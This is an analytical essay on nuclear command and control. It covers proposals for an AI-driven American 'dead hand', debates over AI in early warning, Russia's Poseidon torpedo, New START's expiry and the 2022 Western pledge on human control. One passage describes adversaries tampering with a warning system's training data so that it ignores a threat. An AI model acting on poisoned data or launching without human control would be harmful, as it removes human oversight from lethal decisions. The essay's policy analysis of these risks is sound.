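In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists who had taught nuclear command to the US Air Force, proposed something similar for the United States. Their article, *America Needs a Dead Hand*, which Air University carries, argues that new Russian and Chinese weapons leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and direct the forces. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and a stealthy one might not be detected at all. They also listed Poseidon, the Russian nuclear torpedo, among these weapons.

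Lowther and McGiffin saw four options for the United States. It could build forces that would survive a first strike and respond later, or improve its intelligence and be ready to strike first. It could place its own weapons close enough to frighten its rivals into arms control. Or it could build a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would approve responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces. They admitted that this last option faced a large difficulty, because a computer can master the board game Go by playing it over and over but cannot practice nuclear war this way.

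The reaction was mostly hostile. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the idea as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had misrepresented the proposal, since AI was only one of four options. He was right about the options, but the proposal did describe a system that would "determine the response based on its own assessment of the inbound threat", which is close to Field's summary. Another contributor to War on the Rocks, the defence website that had published the proposal, wanted a better debate than "Terminator GIFs and exasperated tweets".

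The most thorough reply came from Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, who denied in *Whither Skynet* (O'Brien, 2019) that the threat had changed much. Over long distances a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders would have more warning, even if they could not tell where it would land. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast have been a real danger to Washington for decades. He saw the new Russian weapons as ways around American missile defences, which is also how Putin had described them.

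O'Brien accepted the use of AI in intelligence work. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of the Soviet ship Aleksandrovsk loading at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. They did not connect the two until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over. Software that made such connections quickly would be invaluable. A launch system, however, would have to work with whatever information survived, whereas a Go player can always see the stones, even without knowing the opponent's plans. Before a war, an adversary has every reason to feed false data to the sensors, and once fighting starts it will attack the sensors and the networks behind them.

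Lowther answered that nobody should assume the limits of AI in 2019 would still apply in one, five or ten years. He was right, and O'Brien's doubts about whether a computer could handle ambiguity as well as a person have held up less well than the rest of his argument. But the problem with the data remains, because even a much more capable system would depend on sensors that an enemy could fool or destroy.

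Lowther and McGiffin (2024) described the design in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Soon after an election, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president which of these responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming weapons to a chosen response and authorise that response by itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary, much as the Soviet proposal for fully automatic retaliation had envisaged.

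Manual mode has some merit because it involves thinking through the decision in peacetime. By their account, American presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, and would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch the first time they faced the question.

In automatic mode, the American dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin propose would respond to weapons still in flight, whereas Perimeter waits for explosions. Yarynich's whole argument depends on that wait. Lowther and McGiffin write that Perimeter gave Soviet leaders a chance to ride out a first strike, and that an American dead hand "would serve a similar purpose". But their system would preserve the ability to retaliate by launching faster, so a false warning could start a war before anyone had time to find out that it was false.

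Their safeguard is to have several algorithms of different design assess the same data, and to call in a person if they disagree. If three algorithms each raised a false alarm once in a hundred cases, all three would be wrong together once in a million if their errors were unrelated, but once in a hundred if the same thing fooled them all. In 1983, sunlight probably fooled a satellite sensor, and three programs reading that sensor might well have agreed. Lowther and McGiffin point out that the United States also checks satellites against radars. This protects much better than adding algorithms, as long as both kinds of sensor still work.

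### Automation that changes the warning

AI in an early-warning system would change *p*, the leader's estimate of the chance that the attack is real. Schwartz and Horowitz report that scholars disagree about the effects. Some think better detection would give leaders more time to consider a response, while others fear that machines would act so quickly that a conflict could escalate before people stepped in.

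Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, are closer to the pessimists. There is little data on which to train or test such a system, so good results in simulations may not carry over to a real crisis. An adversary could tamper with the training data, perhaps so that the system ignores a particular threat, and nobody might notice until the crisis. They also expect operators under pressure to rely too much on a machine's recommendation because it seems more objective than a colleague's.

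That last risk affects Yarynich's argument. A threshold of 95 percent keeps a leader from acting on doubtful warnings, but not on a false one that a computer reports with 99 percent confidence. Petrov distrusted his computer's confident alarm partly because he knew how poor the equipment was. An officer in 2026 may have much better equipment and less reason to doubt it.

### Other ways to buy time

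A government can lower *q* without a dead hand. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, spare communications links and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight. He also mentioned a "Letter of Last Resort", the sealed instructions that British missile submarines carry in case their government is destroyed. The United States long relied on predelegation. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He called this America's own doomsday machine, with less technology and more people, and wanted the president to revoke the commanders' authority.

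Such measures help only if leaders use the time. A president can still launch while under attack, and that option requires only "medium or high confidence" of a threat from sensor data, according to War on the Rocks. Medium confidence sounds like less than the 0.71 at which the illustrative leader would launch without Perimeter. *Launch Under Attack*, in War on the Rocks, notes that three former heads of US Strategic Command have called for an end to the launch-under-attack policy. James Winnefeld, a retired American admiral, proposed a smaller change in a 2019 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. He argued that a president should be able to order a delayed response, because haste could lead to a nuclear reply to a false warning or to no reply to a real attack.

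Yarynich also came to want measures beyond Perimeter. According to Hoffman's obituary of him, he favoured taking missiles off launch-ready alert because he feared that the alert could lead to an accidental or mistaken launch.

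## Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo

Poseidon is an uncrewed Russian torpedo with a nuclear warhead, powered by a small reactor and meant to cross an ocean. It would help carry out an order to retaliate, while Perimeter passes on such an order. As of early December 2026, Russia was still testing Poseidon and, as far as outsiders can tell, had not put it on combat duty.

A person would almost certainly have to order Poseidon's use. Nearly everyone who describes the torpedo calls it autonomous, but no public evidence suggests that it decides whom to attack. Human control is a harder problem after launch, because the torpedo could travel for three days or more and probably nobody could call it back.

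### From a television picture to a reactor test

In November 2015 Russian television filmed Putin meeting his commanders in Sochi, and the footage showed a page that one of the officers was reading. It described Status-6, a torpedo that would wreck an enemy's coastal economy and leave wide areas too radioactive to use for a long time. The Kremlin said the cameras had filmed secret material by accident. Some analysts suspected a deliberate leak, but the programme was real. Shipbuilders had begun work on a submarine for the weapon in July 2014, according to *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026), an article for the Norwegian news site the Barents Observer.

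*Nuclear Warhead Plus Nuclear Power!*, from the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), traces the idea to the 1950s, when a giant thermonuclear torpedo seemed a possible alternative to missiles for delivering heavy warheads. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that he had once thought of a nuclear-powered torpedo with a 100-megaton charge for use against ports. He dropped the idea after an admiral he consulted was disgusted by it.

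Putin presented the modern version to parliament on 1 March 2018, alongside several other new weapons. He said its reactor was a hundred times smaller than a submarine's and had finished years of tests in December 2017. The name Poseidon came from a public vote soon afterwards.

On 29 October 2025, while meeting wounded soldiers in a Moscow hospital, Putin announced that Russia had tested Poseidon the day before. TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025) quotes him as saying that, for the first time, Russia had both launched the torpedo from a submarine with a booster engine and started its reactor in the same test. Newsday (2025), carrying an Associated Press report, describes it as the first time Poseidon had run on nuclear power. By that account, the reactor first drove the torpedo almost eight years after completing its tests in 2017. A reactor can work on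 a test stand long before it works at sea, so completed reactor tests don't show that the weapon is finished.

Putin said only that the torpedo had run on its reactor for a certain time, which could mean a few minutes or a few hours. Dawn's *Russia tests nuclear-capable Poseidon super torpedo, Putin says* rightly cautions that few details about the weapon are confirmed.

Testing such an engine is also dangerous. The Arms Control Association says that a prototype of the Burevestnik, Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, exploded on an offshore platform in August 2019 and killed five scientists. A torpedo that has run on its reactor is radioactive afterward, and the crew may not be able to recover it.

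### The submarines, and whether the weapon is in service

Shipbuilders began work on the submarine Khabarovsk in 2014, and the navy expected it in 2020. The Sevmash shipyard in Severodvinsk did not launch it until 1 November 2025, three days after Putin announced the reactor test. It first went to sea on 17 August 2026, for trials in the White Sea. Nilsen relied on Russian military blogs for that date because neither the shipyard nor state media had published anything official. The Ukrainian outlet BlackSeaNews (2026), in *Russia Has Completed the Submarine "Khabarovsk"*, credits the news to the Centre for Analysis of Strategies and Technologies, a Moscow defence think tank. The exact day could be wrong, but there is no serious doubt that the submarine sailed.

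The design uses the hull of the Borei class, Russia's newest ballistic missile submarines, without the missile section. Khabarovsk can reportedly carry six Poseidons. Work on a second boat, the Orenburg, began in 2025, and Nilsen could not establish whether a third had been started. Khabarovsk is to join the Pacific Fleet, which is building a special facility for the weapon, and the Orenburg will probably go to the Northern Fleet.

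Russian and Ukrainian accounts disagree about when the navy will get Khabarovsk. The popular Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty (2026) gave the end of 2026 in *Terror of the Oceans Has Frightened the West*. BlackSeaNews thinks 2027 more likely, and ifeng, summarising an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, gives one to two years from October 2026. The later dates look more likely, because Khabarovsk is already six years late and first sailed in August, so it would have to finish its trials in about four months to meet the earliest date. Putin visited the yard on 27 November, but for a ceremony for a different submarine, the Perm, which carries cruise missiles (Kommersant, 2026, *Putin Told of the Completion of Tests of the Nuclear Submarine "Perm"*).

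Official statements have blurred the difference between having a carrier for Poseidon and having the weapon itself. On 26 July 2026 the navy's commander, Admiral Aleksandr Moiseev, said on television that the fleet already had a carrier for Poseidon (Stanislav Mamrov, *Navy Chief Confirms the Fleet Has a Carrier for "Poseidon" Drones*, on the state broadcaster's site Vesti, 2026). The Khabarovsk had not yet sailed, so Moiseev must have meant the Belgorod, a converted submarine that reportedly has four launchers. A quick reader could easily take his statement to mean that Poseidon was in service.

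Putin contradicted that reading the same day. Aleksei Petrov (2026), also writing for Vesti, reported in *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle "Poseidon" Will Soon Go on Combat Duty* that Putin told sailors Poseidon was in its final stage and Russia was "moving towards" completing the work and putting it on combat duty. By late October, the specialists Izvestia consulted expected the first torpedoes to be on duty by the end of the 2020s. One of them, Dmitry Kornev, thought the Belgorod would probably complete the full test programme before that.

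BlackSeaNews, a Ukrainian outlet, adds that there is no public proof of a finished weapon. It has reason to belittle Poseidon, but on this point it agrees with Putin. Russia could perhaps arm a test torpedo in an emergency and send it out on the Belgorod, but nobody has shown that it can, and this would be an improvisation without regular patrols or a trained force.

### What the figures are worth

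Most of the published figures probably come from the 2015 page or from Russian officials, and outlets have since copied them from one another, so articles that agree on a range of 10,000 kilometres are not independent evidence for it. Some of the speeds come from *"You Can't Reach It, Can't Catch It and Can't Cancel the Strike"*, by Margarita Surikova (2026) for the Russian site Lenta. Putin's comparison with the Sarmat, Russia's new heavy intercontinental missile, appears in Rediff's *Russia tests nuclear-powered submersible drone with unlimited range* (2025).

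| Property | Reported value | Where it comes from | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 24 m, or about 20 m | Nilsen; ifeng | Fairly good, since the torpedo has to fit submarines that outsiders can see |
| Diameter | Up to 2 m | ifeng | Fairly good, for the same reason |
| Range | 10,000 km, or "unlimited" | Nilsen; Rediff | Plausible with a reactor, but Russia has announced no run of that length |
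| Depth | About 1,000 m | Nilsen; Mamrov | Plausible, with no public test data |
| Speed | 60 to 70 knots | Surikova | Possible, with no public test data |
| Speed, higher claims | 100 knots, or 200 km/h (108 knots) | Surikova; Mamrov | Doubtful |
| Yield | 2 megatons, or 100 megatons | TASS in 2018; press reports after 2015 | The lower figure is likelier, but neither is confirmed |

The higher speeds are doubtful because they would take so much power. Water resistance grows with roughly the square of speed, so the power needed to overcome it grows with roughly the cube. Going from 70 knots to 100 would therefore take about 2.9 times as much power from a reactor that is already supposed to be remarkably small. Techniques such as wrapping a torpedo in a bubble of gas can reduce the resistance over short distances, but nobody has shown how they would work for thousands of kilometres at great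 depth.

Speed also conflicts with stealth, and Russian commentators tend to claim both. Dmitry Boltenkov, another of Izvestia's experts, says that only chance would reveal the torpedo at working depth and a quiet speed (Ivan Potapov, 2026, *Russian Nuclear "Poseidon" Will Stand Watch Somewhere in the Ocean*). That may well be true of a slow Poseidon, but one making 70 knots would be very loud. It would be hard to catch from behind, though a defender who heard it coming could try to place a weapon in its path.

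TASS attributed the two-megaton figure for Poseidon's yield to an unnamed defence industry source. The 100-megaton figure circulated in the press after the Status-6 disclosure, but no one has produced a document to support it, and it would be about twice the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. Putin's remark that Poseidon is "much more powerful" than the Sarmat does little to clarify the yield, because a two-megaton warhead would be more powerful than any single warhead on a Sarmat, but probably not more powerful than the missile's full load of ten or so.

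### The radioactive tsunami

The most famous claim about Poseidon is that it could flood a coast with a radioactive wave. Dawn's report repeats it, and Boltenkov told Izvestia that the weapon guaranteed both a nuclear explosion and a tsunami that would sweep away everything along an opponent's shore. BlackSeaNews says calculations and modelling have repeatedly refuted the claim as applied to Britain. It names no study, but a rough calculation largely supports the refutation.

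Seismologists put the energy in the waves of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at about one megaton. If a two-megaton explosion turned 5 percent of its energy into waves, they would carry 0.1 megaton, a tenth of the 2004 figure. On the same assumption, a 100-megaton explosion would put five megatons into waves, so energy alone does not rule out a major tsunami from the largest imagined version of Poseidon.

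The shape of the waves is a stronger reason to doubt the claim. The 2004 earthquake moved the seabed along more than a thousand kilometres and produced very long waves, which can cross an ocean without losing much height. An explosion pushes water out from a single point. Its waves are much shorter and spread in widening circles, and many would break in shallow water before reaching the coast.

In July 1946 the United States set off a bomb of about 20 kilotons under water at Bikini Atoll, in the Baker test. The highest wave was nearly 30 metres tall about 300 metres from the explosion, but under 3 metres at 3.7 kilometres. Height fell roughly in inverse proportion to distance, so a wave of 20 metres at 10 kilometres would be about 2 metres at 100 kilometres. Such a wave could still wreck a waterfront close to the explosion, but it could not sweep over Britain.

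The "radioactive" half of the claim is much better supported. Baker drenched the target ships in contaminated spray, and the US Navy gave up trying to clean many of them. A Poseidon that exploded in a harbour would destroy the port by blast and coat much of the surrounding city in fallout. This is also closer to the long-lasting coastal contamination described in the 2015 page.

### What "autonomous" covers

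Russia's 2024 doctrine reserves the decision on nuclear use for the president, with no exception for Poseidon. The order to launch it would most likely reach the submarine through the same chain as an order to fire ballistic missiles, and the crew would have to act on it, though this is an inference. If so, people would be in the loop both when the leadership authorises use and when the crew launches. The order might also come through Perimeter if the leaders were dead, though there are no public reports that Russia has connected the two systems.

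Once it leaves the submarine, the torpedo has to navigate on its own. Satellite navigation signals don't penetrate seawater, so it probably relies on an inertial system, which works out position by measuring every change in speed and direction. Small errors in these measurements add up. If the system drifted by one nautical mile a day, a torpedo that travelled for 77 hours would be off by about three nautical miles, or six kilometres. That might not matter for a multi-megaton warhead aimed at a city, but it could matter a great deal at the entrance to a harbour. The torpedo could correct its position by comparing the seabed with a stored map, but it would have to send out sound that others might hear. This account is inferred from how other underwater vehicles work.

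Aleksei Leonkov, a Russian military commentator whom Surikova quotes, says that each Poseidon can be given a specific target and follow a complicated route. Both abilities are consistent with people choosing the target and route before launch. Following a preset route around an island requires automation, but not a choice about whom to attack.

Leonkov lists large naval strike groups among the targets, along with bases and ports, and Boltenkov agrees. But ships move, and an aircraft carrier at 30 knots can travel nearly 4,300 kilometres in 77 hours. A Poseidon fired from across an ocean could find the carrier only if it received updates on its position, or had sensors and software to search for ships and pick one. In the second case, the torpedo would be selecting its own target in the sense that worries critics of autonomous weapons. Russia has published nothing to show that Poseidon can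 do this. According to Army Recognition, a defence news site that Surikova cites, the weapon is better suited to fixed targets, which will be in the same place after one to four days. A submarine could also fire it at a moving fleet from much closer.

Nobody outside the programme knows when the warhead arms. Designers normally keep a warhead unarmed until it is well away from the crew that launched it, and Poseidon's might stay unarmed until the torpedo reached a set position near the target. That would protect the ocean along the route if the torpedo broke down. But detonation would then depend partly on the navigation system, since an error in position could arm the warhead in the wrong place.

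Contact after launch is hard for physical reasons. Navies use very low radio frequencies to reach submerged submarines, and Russia has a transmitter on the Kola Peninsula that works at 82 hertz. In seawater, a signal at that frequency loses almost two-thirds of its strength every 28 metres. About 3 percent is left at 100 metres, and at 1,000 metres the signal is too weak for a receiver to detect. Sound travels much farther and could cross 10,000 kilometres in under two hours, but a torpedo running at 70 knots would have to detect it over its own noise.

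A recall would therefore work best if the torpedo slowed down and came up to listen at set times. Engineers could program it to do this, but they might choose not to because an enemy who learned the recall code could disarm the weapon. The same concern applies to ballistic missiles. Leonkov, a commentator rather than a designer, says flatly that nobody can cancel a Poseidon strike, a claim he made while boasting that no defence against the torpedo exists. He is probably right, but this is still an inference from the public evidence.

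According to Potapov, Boltenkov described a different mode, in which a Poseidon could wait motionless somewhere in the ocean and "come to life" when it received a signal. A torpedo that can receive an order to start could presumably also receive an order to stand down, at least until it set off. This mode, if it exists, would remove people from another step, carrying out the order. Somebody would still have to send the signal, but the torpedo would start once the signal matched the code, with no submarine crew to question a strange order or fail to carry it out.

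### Three days under water

At 70 knots, or about 130 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would take 77 hours to travel 10,000 kilometres. The table also includes a slower speed, at which the torpedo might be quieter, and a shorter route of 6,000 kilometres. That is roughly the distance to San Francisco from Kamchatka, where BlackSeaNews expects Khabarovsk to be based.

| Speed | 10,000 km | 6,000 km |
|---|---|---|
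| 20 knots (assumed quiet speed) | 270 hours | 162 hours |
| 60 knots | 90 hours | 54 hours |
| 70 knots | 77 hours | 46 hours |
| 100 knots | 54 hours | 32 hours |

An intercontinental ballistic missile covers a similar distance in about half an hour, and nobody can recall it either. In the strict sense, a president gives up as much control by launching a missile as by launching a Poseidon. But far more can change during the torpedo's three-day journey than during the missile's flight.

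Suppose a false warning led Russia to launch missiles and a Poseidon torpedo. The missiles would land before anyone could do much about the mistake. The torpedo would still be more than three days from its target when Moscow learned that no attack had taken place. If Russia could recall it, the long journey would give people more control than they have over a missile. If not, Moscow could at best tell Washington where the torpedo was heading and help hunt for it while people left the target city. That would still help if Washington believed the message.

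The delay also makes it harder to end a war. Two governments might agree to stop after a limited exchange while a Poseidon was still two days from the American coast, and its explosion would then look like a broken ceasefire. A leader would have to bargain before launching, because afterwards he could no longer offer to hold the weapon back.

### Insurance, redundancy or theatre

Russia's case for Poseidon starts from missile defence. Bendett and colleagues write that Russia's five major new nuclear-capable programmes are meant to get past present and future American defences and guarantee a second strike. Interceptors built to hit missiles in flight cannot stop a torpedo. Nilsen calls Poseidon a second-strike weapon for use after the first exchange of warheads, and Leonkov says that it comes after the strategic missiles have struck.

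A second strike that Russia's leaders could count on might even help stability, as Yarynich argued about Perimeter. Poseidon is too slow to be a good weapon for a surprise attack from Russian waters, since the victim's missiles would have landed in Russia days before the torpedo arrived.

The objection is that Russia already has this assurance. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California designed to stop intercontinental missiles. Russia has been able to deploy about 1,550 strategic warheads. If an American first strike destroyed nine-tenths of them and every interceptor then hit a separate warhead, both very generous assumptions, 111 would still get through. Three Khabarovsk-class submarines with six torpedoes each, plus the Belgorod with four, would add 22, but these would depend on four boats that American submarines could try to follow from port.

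Moscow can reply that it is planning for the defences of the 2040s. President Trump's Golden Dome project, announced in 2025, is supposed to include interceptors in space, and a torpedo is insurance against whatever defences the project produces. That is a fair reason to preserve the design but a weaker reason to deploy the weapon now, because Russia can add warheads and decoys to its ordinary missiles much more cheaply than it can build special submarines.

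Some critics conclude that Poseidon is mainly for frightening people. Bendett and colleagues say of Russia's announcements about its new weapons that "the message itself becomes the weapon", and the news coverage supports their view. After Putin's remarks on 26 July 2026, the British tabloid Daily Express called the torpedo terrifying. Two days later, Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian government's newspaper, and Vesti both cited the Express article as evidence that the West had taken Putin's words as a warning. Taisiya Zakharova's Vesti story, *The West Took Putin's Words about "Poseidon" as a Warning* (2026), also reports Medvedev's remark that Moscow should help to make living conditions in Britain as hard as possible and that Poseidon was the best tool for it.

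Twelve years of shipbuilding, a second purpose-built boat and a new base in the Pacific suggest that the navy expects to carry the weapon on real patrols. If Russia only wanted headlines, an occasional announcement and one converted submarine would be enough. The programme probably serves both purposes, and its backers in the shipyards and design bureaus have their own reasons to keep it going.

The more serious danger is deployment before a war. Poseidon's slowness is reassuring only if it starts far away. From 100 kilometres off the American coast, a torpedo travelling at 70 knots would arrive in about 46 minutes, not much longer than a missile from Russia would take, and it would give off no flash for a satellite to detect. Boltenkov's motionless torpedo could wait at that distance for weeks.

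An American commander who found a Poseidon in coastal waters would have no good choice. With no crew to contact, he could not tell whether it was on patrol, broken down or already on its way to a target. Destroying it might scatter a reactor in those waters and give Moscow a reason to claim an attack on its nuclear forces. Leaving it alone would risk an attack that perhaps nobody could call off. Russia has not said it would deploy Poseidon this way, and it could remove most of this particular danger by keeping the torpedoes on their submarines until it gave the order to fire.

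### Outside New START

Poseidon never counted under New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, and a torpedo is none of these. Either side could, however, raise the emergence of a new kind of strategic weapon in a joint commission. The United States wanted to discuss Russia's new systems, but Moscow held that Poseidon was outside the treaty's scope. Moscow had a good argument based on the treaty's text, although a weapon that can destroy a city from another continent is strategic in the ordinary sense.

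Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Those limits did not cover Poseidon, so the offer would not have restricted it, and the treaty's expiry removed no limit on it. The expiry did end the agreed forum where the two countries could have argued about such a limit, though the suspension had already made that forum mostly useless.

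A successor treaty could cover Poseidon fairly simply. Negotiators could count launch tubes, as they used to for submarine missiles, and the submarines that carry Poseidon are few, distinctive and visible in harbour. Russia might want limits on American missile defence in return, since it says Poseidon is a response to that defence.

Torpedoes left waiting in the ocean would be much harder to deal with. The Seabed Treaty of 1971, to which both countries belong, bans placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. It would arguably prohibit a Poseidon resting on the bottom but might not cover one hovering a few metres above it. Inspectors would have some assurance that no torpedo had been left behind if they counted six full tubes when a submarine left port and six when it returned, but only if Russia let them look inside the tubes.

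## The 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France, and Russia's absence

Counting launch tubes could show how many Poseidons a submarine carries, but not whether a person has to order their launch. Governments have so far offered only promises on that question. The United States, Britain and France made the most influential one in a three-page working paper dated 29 July 2022, written for a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Russia was not a co-author, but there is no public evidence that anybody asked it to join, so its absence does not show that it refused. The three governments also accused Russia of a war of aggression in the paper's first paragraph.

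### The seventh item on a list

NPT members meet every few years to review how the treaty is working. Any member can submit a working paper, which commits only the states that submit it. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), the three governments listed nine measures for reducing nuclear risk that they thought the conference "could endorse". The measures include better communication channels between capitals and a promise not to aim nuclear weapons at any other state's territory.

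Human control is the seventh item. "Consistent with long-standing policy", the three states will "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" what they call "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" ("employment" is the military word for use). With the opening phrase, they present the promise as a description of what they already did, and none of them announced that it was giving anything up.

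In the fifth item, the three states promise procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. This promise is harder to reconcile with practice, because an American president who wanted to launch before incoming missiles landed might have less than ten minutes to decide.

### What "informing and executing" adds

The 2022 wording covers the steps before and after a decision to use nuclear weapons, as well as the decision itself. "Informing" includes the sensors, the assessment of the warning and the briefing of the leader, while "executing" includes the transmission of the order and the launch. A government could promise much less by saying only that a person will make the decision. A president would keep that promise even if the strike was ordered because of a computer's false alarm, or if the order then passed through machines to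 a missile with no crew.

The three governments did not state that a person makes the decision. They took this for granted, presumably because a "sovereign" decision belongs to a head of state or government. They also left it unclear whether "executing" includes calling off a strike. The United States went further on its own in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy. The Arms Control Association quotes it as promising a human "in the loop" for presidential decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

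The three governments did not define the clause's key terms. Suppose software combines satellite and radar data, rates an attack as 99 percent likely, and gives an officer thirty seconds to pass the warning on. The officer is involved, but whether he is in control depends on two things the clause does not address: whether he can check the result against other information, and what happens if he does nothing.

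It also does not rule out any particular technology, since the paper mentions neither artificial intelligence nor automation. American policymakers wanted AI in the "informing" stage. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US government, recommended a similar pledge in 2021. In a footnote to that recommendation, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners added that AI should help with early warning and with combining data from several sensors. Such use is compatible with the 2022 clause only if an officer's review of the software's output counts as control.

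Whether Russia's own arrangements would meet the pledge depends on how it is read. Russian operators have limited say over a computer's alarm, which would seem to breach the "informing" half. Perimeter with a crew in the bunker would probably satisfy the "executing" half. Fully automatic operation would breach that half on any natural reading, although it could be argued that the leaders exercised their control when they switched the system on.

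### A promise that nobody can check

The three governments supported research into verifying disarmament, but offered no way to check their seventh promise, on human control. Outsiders would need access to command software and launch procedures, which are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. NSCAI conceded that pledges on human control "would not be verifiable", but thought them worth having as a response to "a classic prisoner's dilemma". A state that is confident others are not building risky command systems has less reason to build one itself.

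This reasoning has some force, but the commissioners were describing states that would rather hold back as long as others do, which is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by automating, whatever the other does, so an uncheckable promise to hold back is worthless. Suppose instead that each state gives mutual restraint a value of 3, automating alone 2, both automating 1, and holding back alone 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *r*, the expected value of restraint is 3*r* and that of automating is *r* + 1, so it will hold back only if *r* is above one half. A public pledge that raises *r* from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore lead the state to hold back instead of automating, even if nobody can verify the pledge. But it will not change *r* for a government that disbelieves everything its rival says.

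An American pledge to keep humans in control does not address the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. The Soviet Union feared a decapitating strike, which an American president could order with a human in control of every step. The commissioners saw part of the problem. They noted that some leaders might automate because they trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order, and that a political agreement would probably not change this.

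### A paper Russia could not have signed

On 3 January 2022, seven months before the conference, the leaders of the five nuclear states that the NPT recognises (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They had timed the declaration for the opening of the conference, which the pandemic then delayed for the fourth time. Wan writes in *The 10th review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* that any chance of following up this show of unity ended when Russia invaded Ukraine in February.

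In their July working paper, the three Western powers reaffirmed the January declaration, condemned Russia's "reckless nuclear actions", and called on Russia to recommit to the declaration "in words and deeds". They also described themselves as "responsible custodians" of nuclear weapons. Russia could not have co-signed such a paper, whatever it thought of the seventh item.

It is not publicly known whether the three governments showed Russia a draft or offered it the human control clause separately, and there is no public sign that Russia objected to the clause. China was also absent from the paper, but it agreed to a similar statement with the United States two years later. A state's absence in 2022 is therefore weak evidence of its view on human control.

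At the conference, the argument over the paper was about threats. The United States, Britain and France had rejected nuclear rhetoric meant for "coercion, intimidation or blackmail", while maintaining that nuclear weapons should deter aggression. Rosa Hernández and Kimball (2022), in *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*, report that the three governments wanted the conference to condemn threats Putin had made in February and April. Austria, Costa Rica and Ireland replied that every nuclear threat was unlawful and that dividing threats into good and bad ones did not help. They had a point, since deterrence is itself a threat. Russia denied making any threats, and on 2 August it called the accusation "utterly unfounded" and "detached from reality", according to the Arms Control Association.

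Russia did block the conference's final document on 26 August, but for a different reason. The draft stressed the importance of Ukrainian control over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had seized in March. Russia demanded changes to that paragraph and several others, which the other states would not accept. Wan adds that Russia wanted to amend the passage on the security assurances Ukraine had received in 1994, when it agreed to give up the Soviet weapons on its soil.

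Human control played no visible part in the conference's collapse. Wan's list of the risk-reduction steps in the draft includes regular talks on doctrine and keeping weapons at the lowest possible alert levels, but no pledge on human control. Even without the quarrel over Zaporizhzhia, the conference would apparently have ended with no Russian commitment on human control.

### The appeals to Moscow

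The American commission had wanted Washington to press Russia for a matching statement and to discuss AI's effect on crises in the two countries' existing security dialogue. Outside arms control experts had urged the commissioners to support such talks, according to the association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. But the dialogue last met in January 2022, and the United States paused it after Russia invaded Ukraine. The obvious forum for raising the three powers' pledge with Russia was therefore already suspended when they published it.

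Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, returned to the subject in June 2023 in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association* (Sullivan, 2023). He proposed that the five powers first agree to notify one another of missile launches, and listed keeping a "human-in-the-loop" among several areas where they might then do more. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* described this as a planned global accord, which is firmer than anything in the speech.

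In Moscow's first response, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the speech "important and positive", and Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, said Russia would consider a formal proposal. Two weeks later Ryabkov said productive talks were hardly possible unless the West changed its "aggressive anti-Russian policy". The Arms Control Association, which reported these reactions, mentions no Russian comment specifically on human control.

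The United States sent Russia a diplomatic note in September 2023 suggesting how to proceed after New START expired. Russia rejected it three months later, citing American support for Ukraine, the US official Mallory Stewart said in Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024). It is not known whether the note mentioned human control.

The most direct appeal came on 2 May 2024, when Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters that the United States, Britain and France had all committed themselves to human control, and that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation" (The Japan Times, 2024). He thought the five powers might make such a statement together, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. As reported, Dean asked only that people,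 not AI, make the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is less than the 2022 clause covers.

Russia does not appear to have answered him in public. In late June, someone at a Moscow conference asked Ryabkov whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of competition over AI. He replied that recent work on nuclear deterrence would protect Russia "for decades to come", as The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Moscow nuclear ready for AI era* (2024) reports. His answer concerned the strength of Russia's arsenal, and news reports of the event do not record him saying who would control it.

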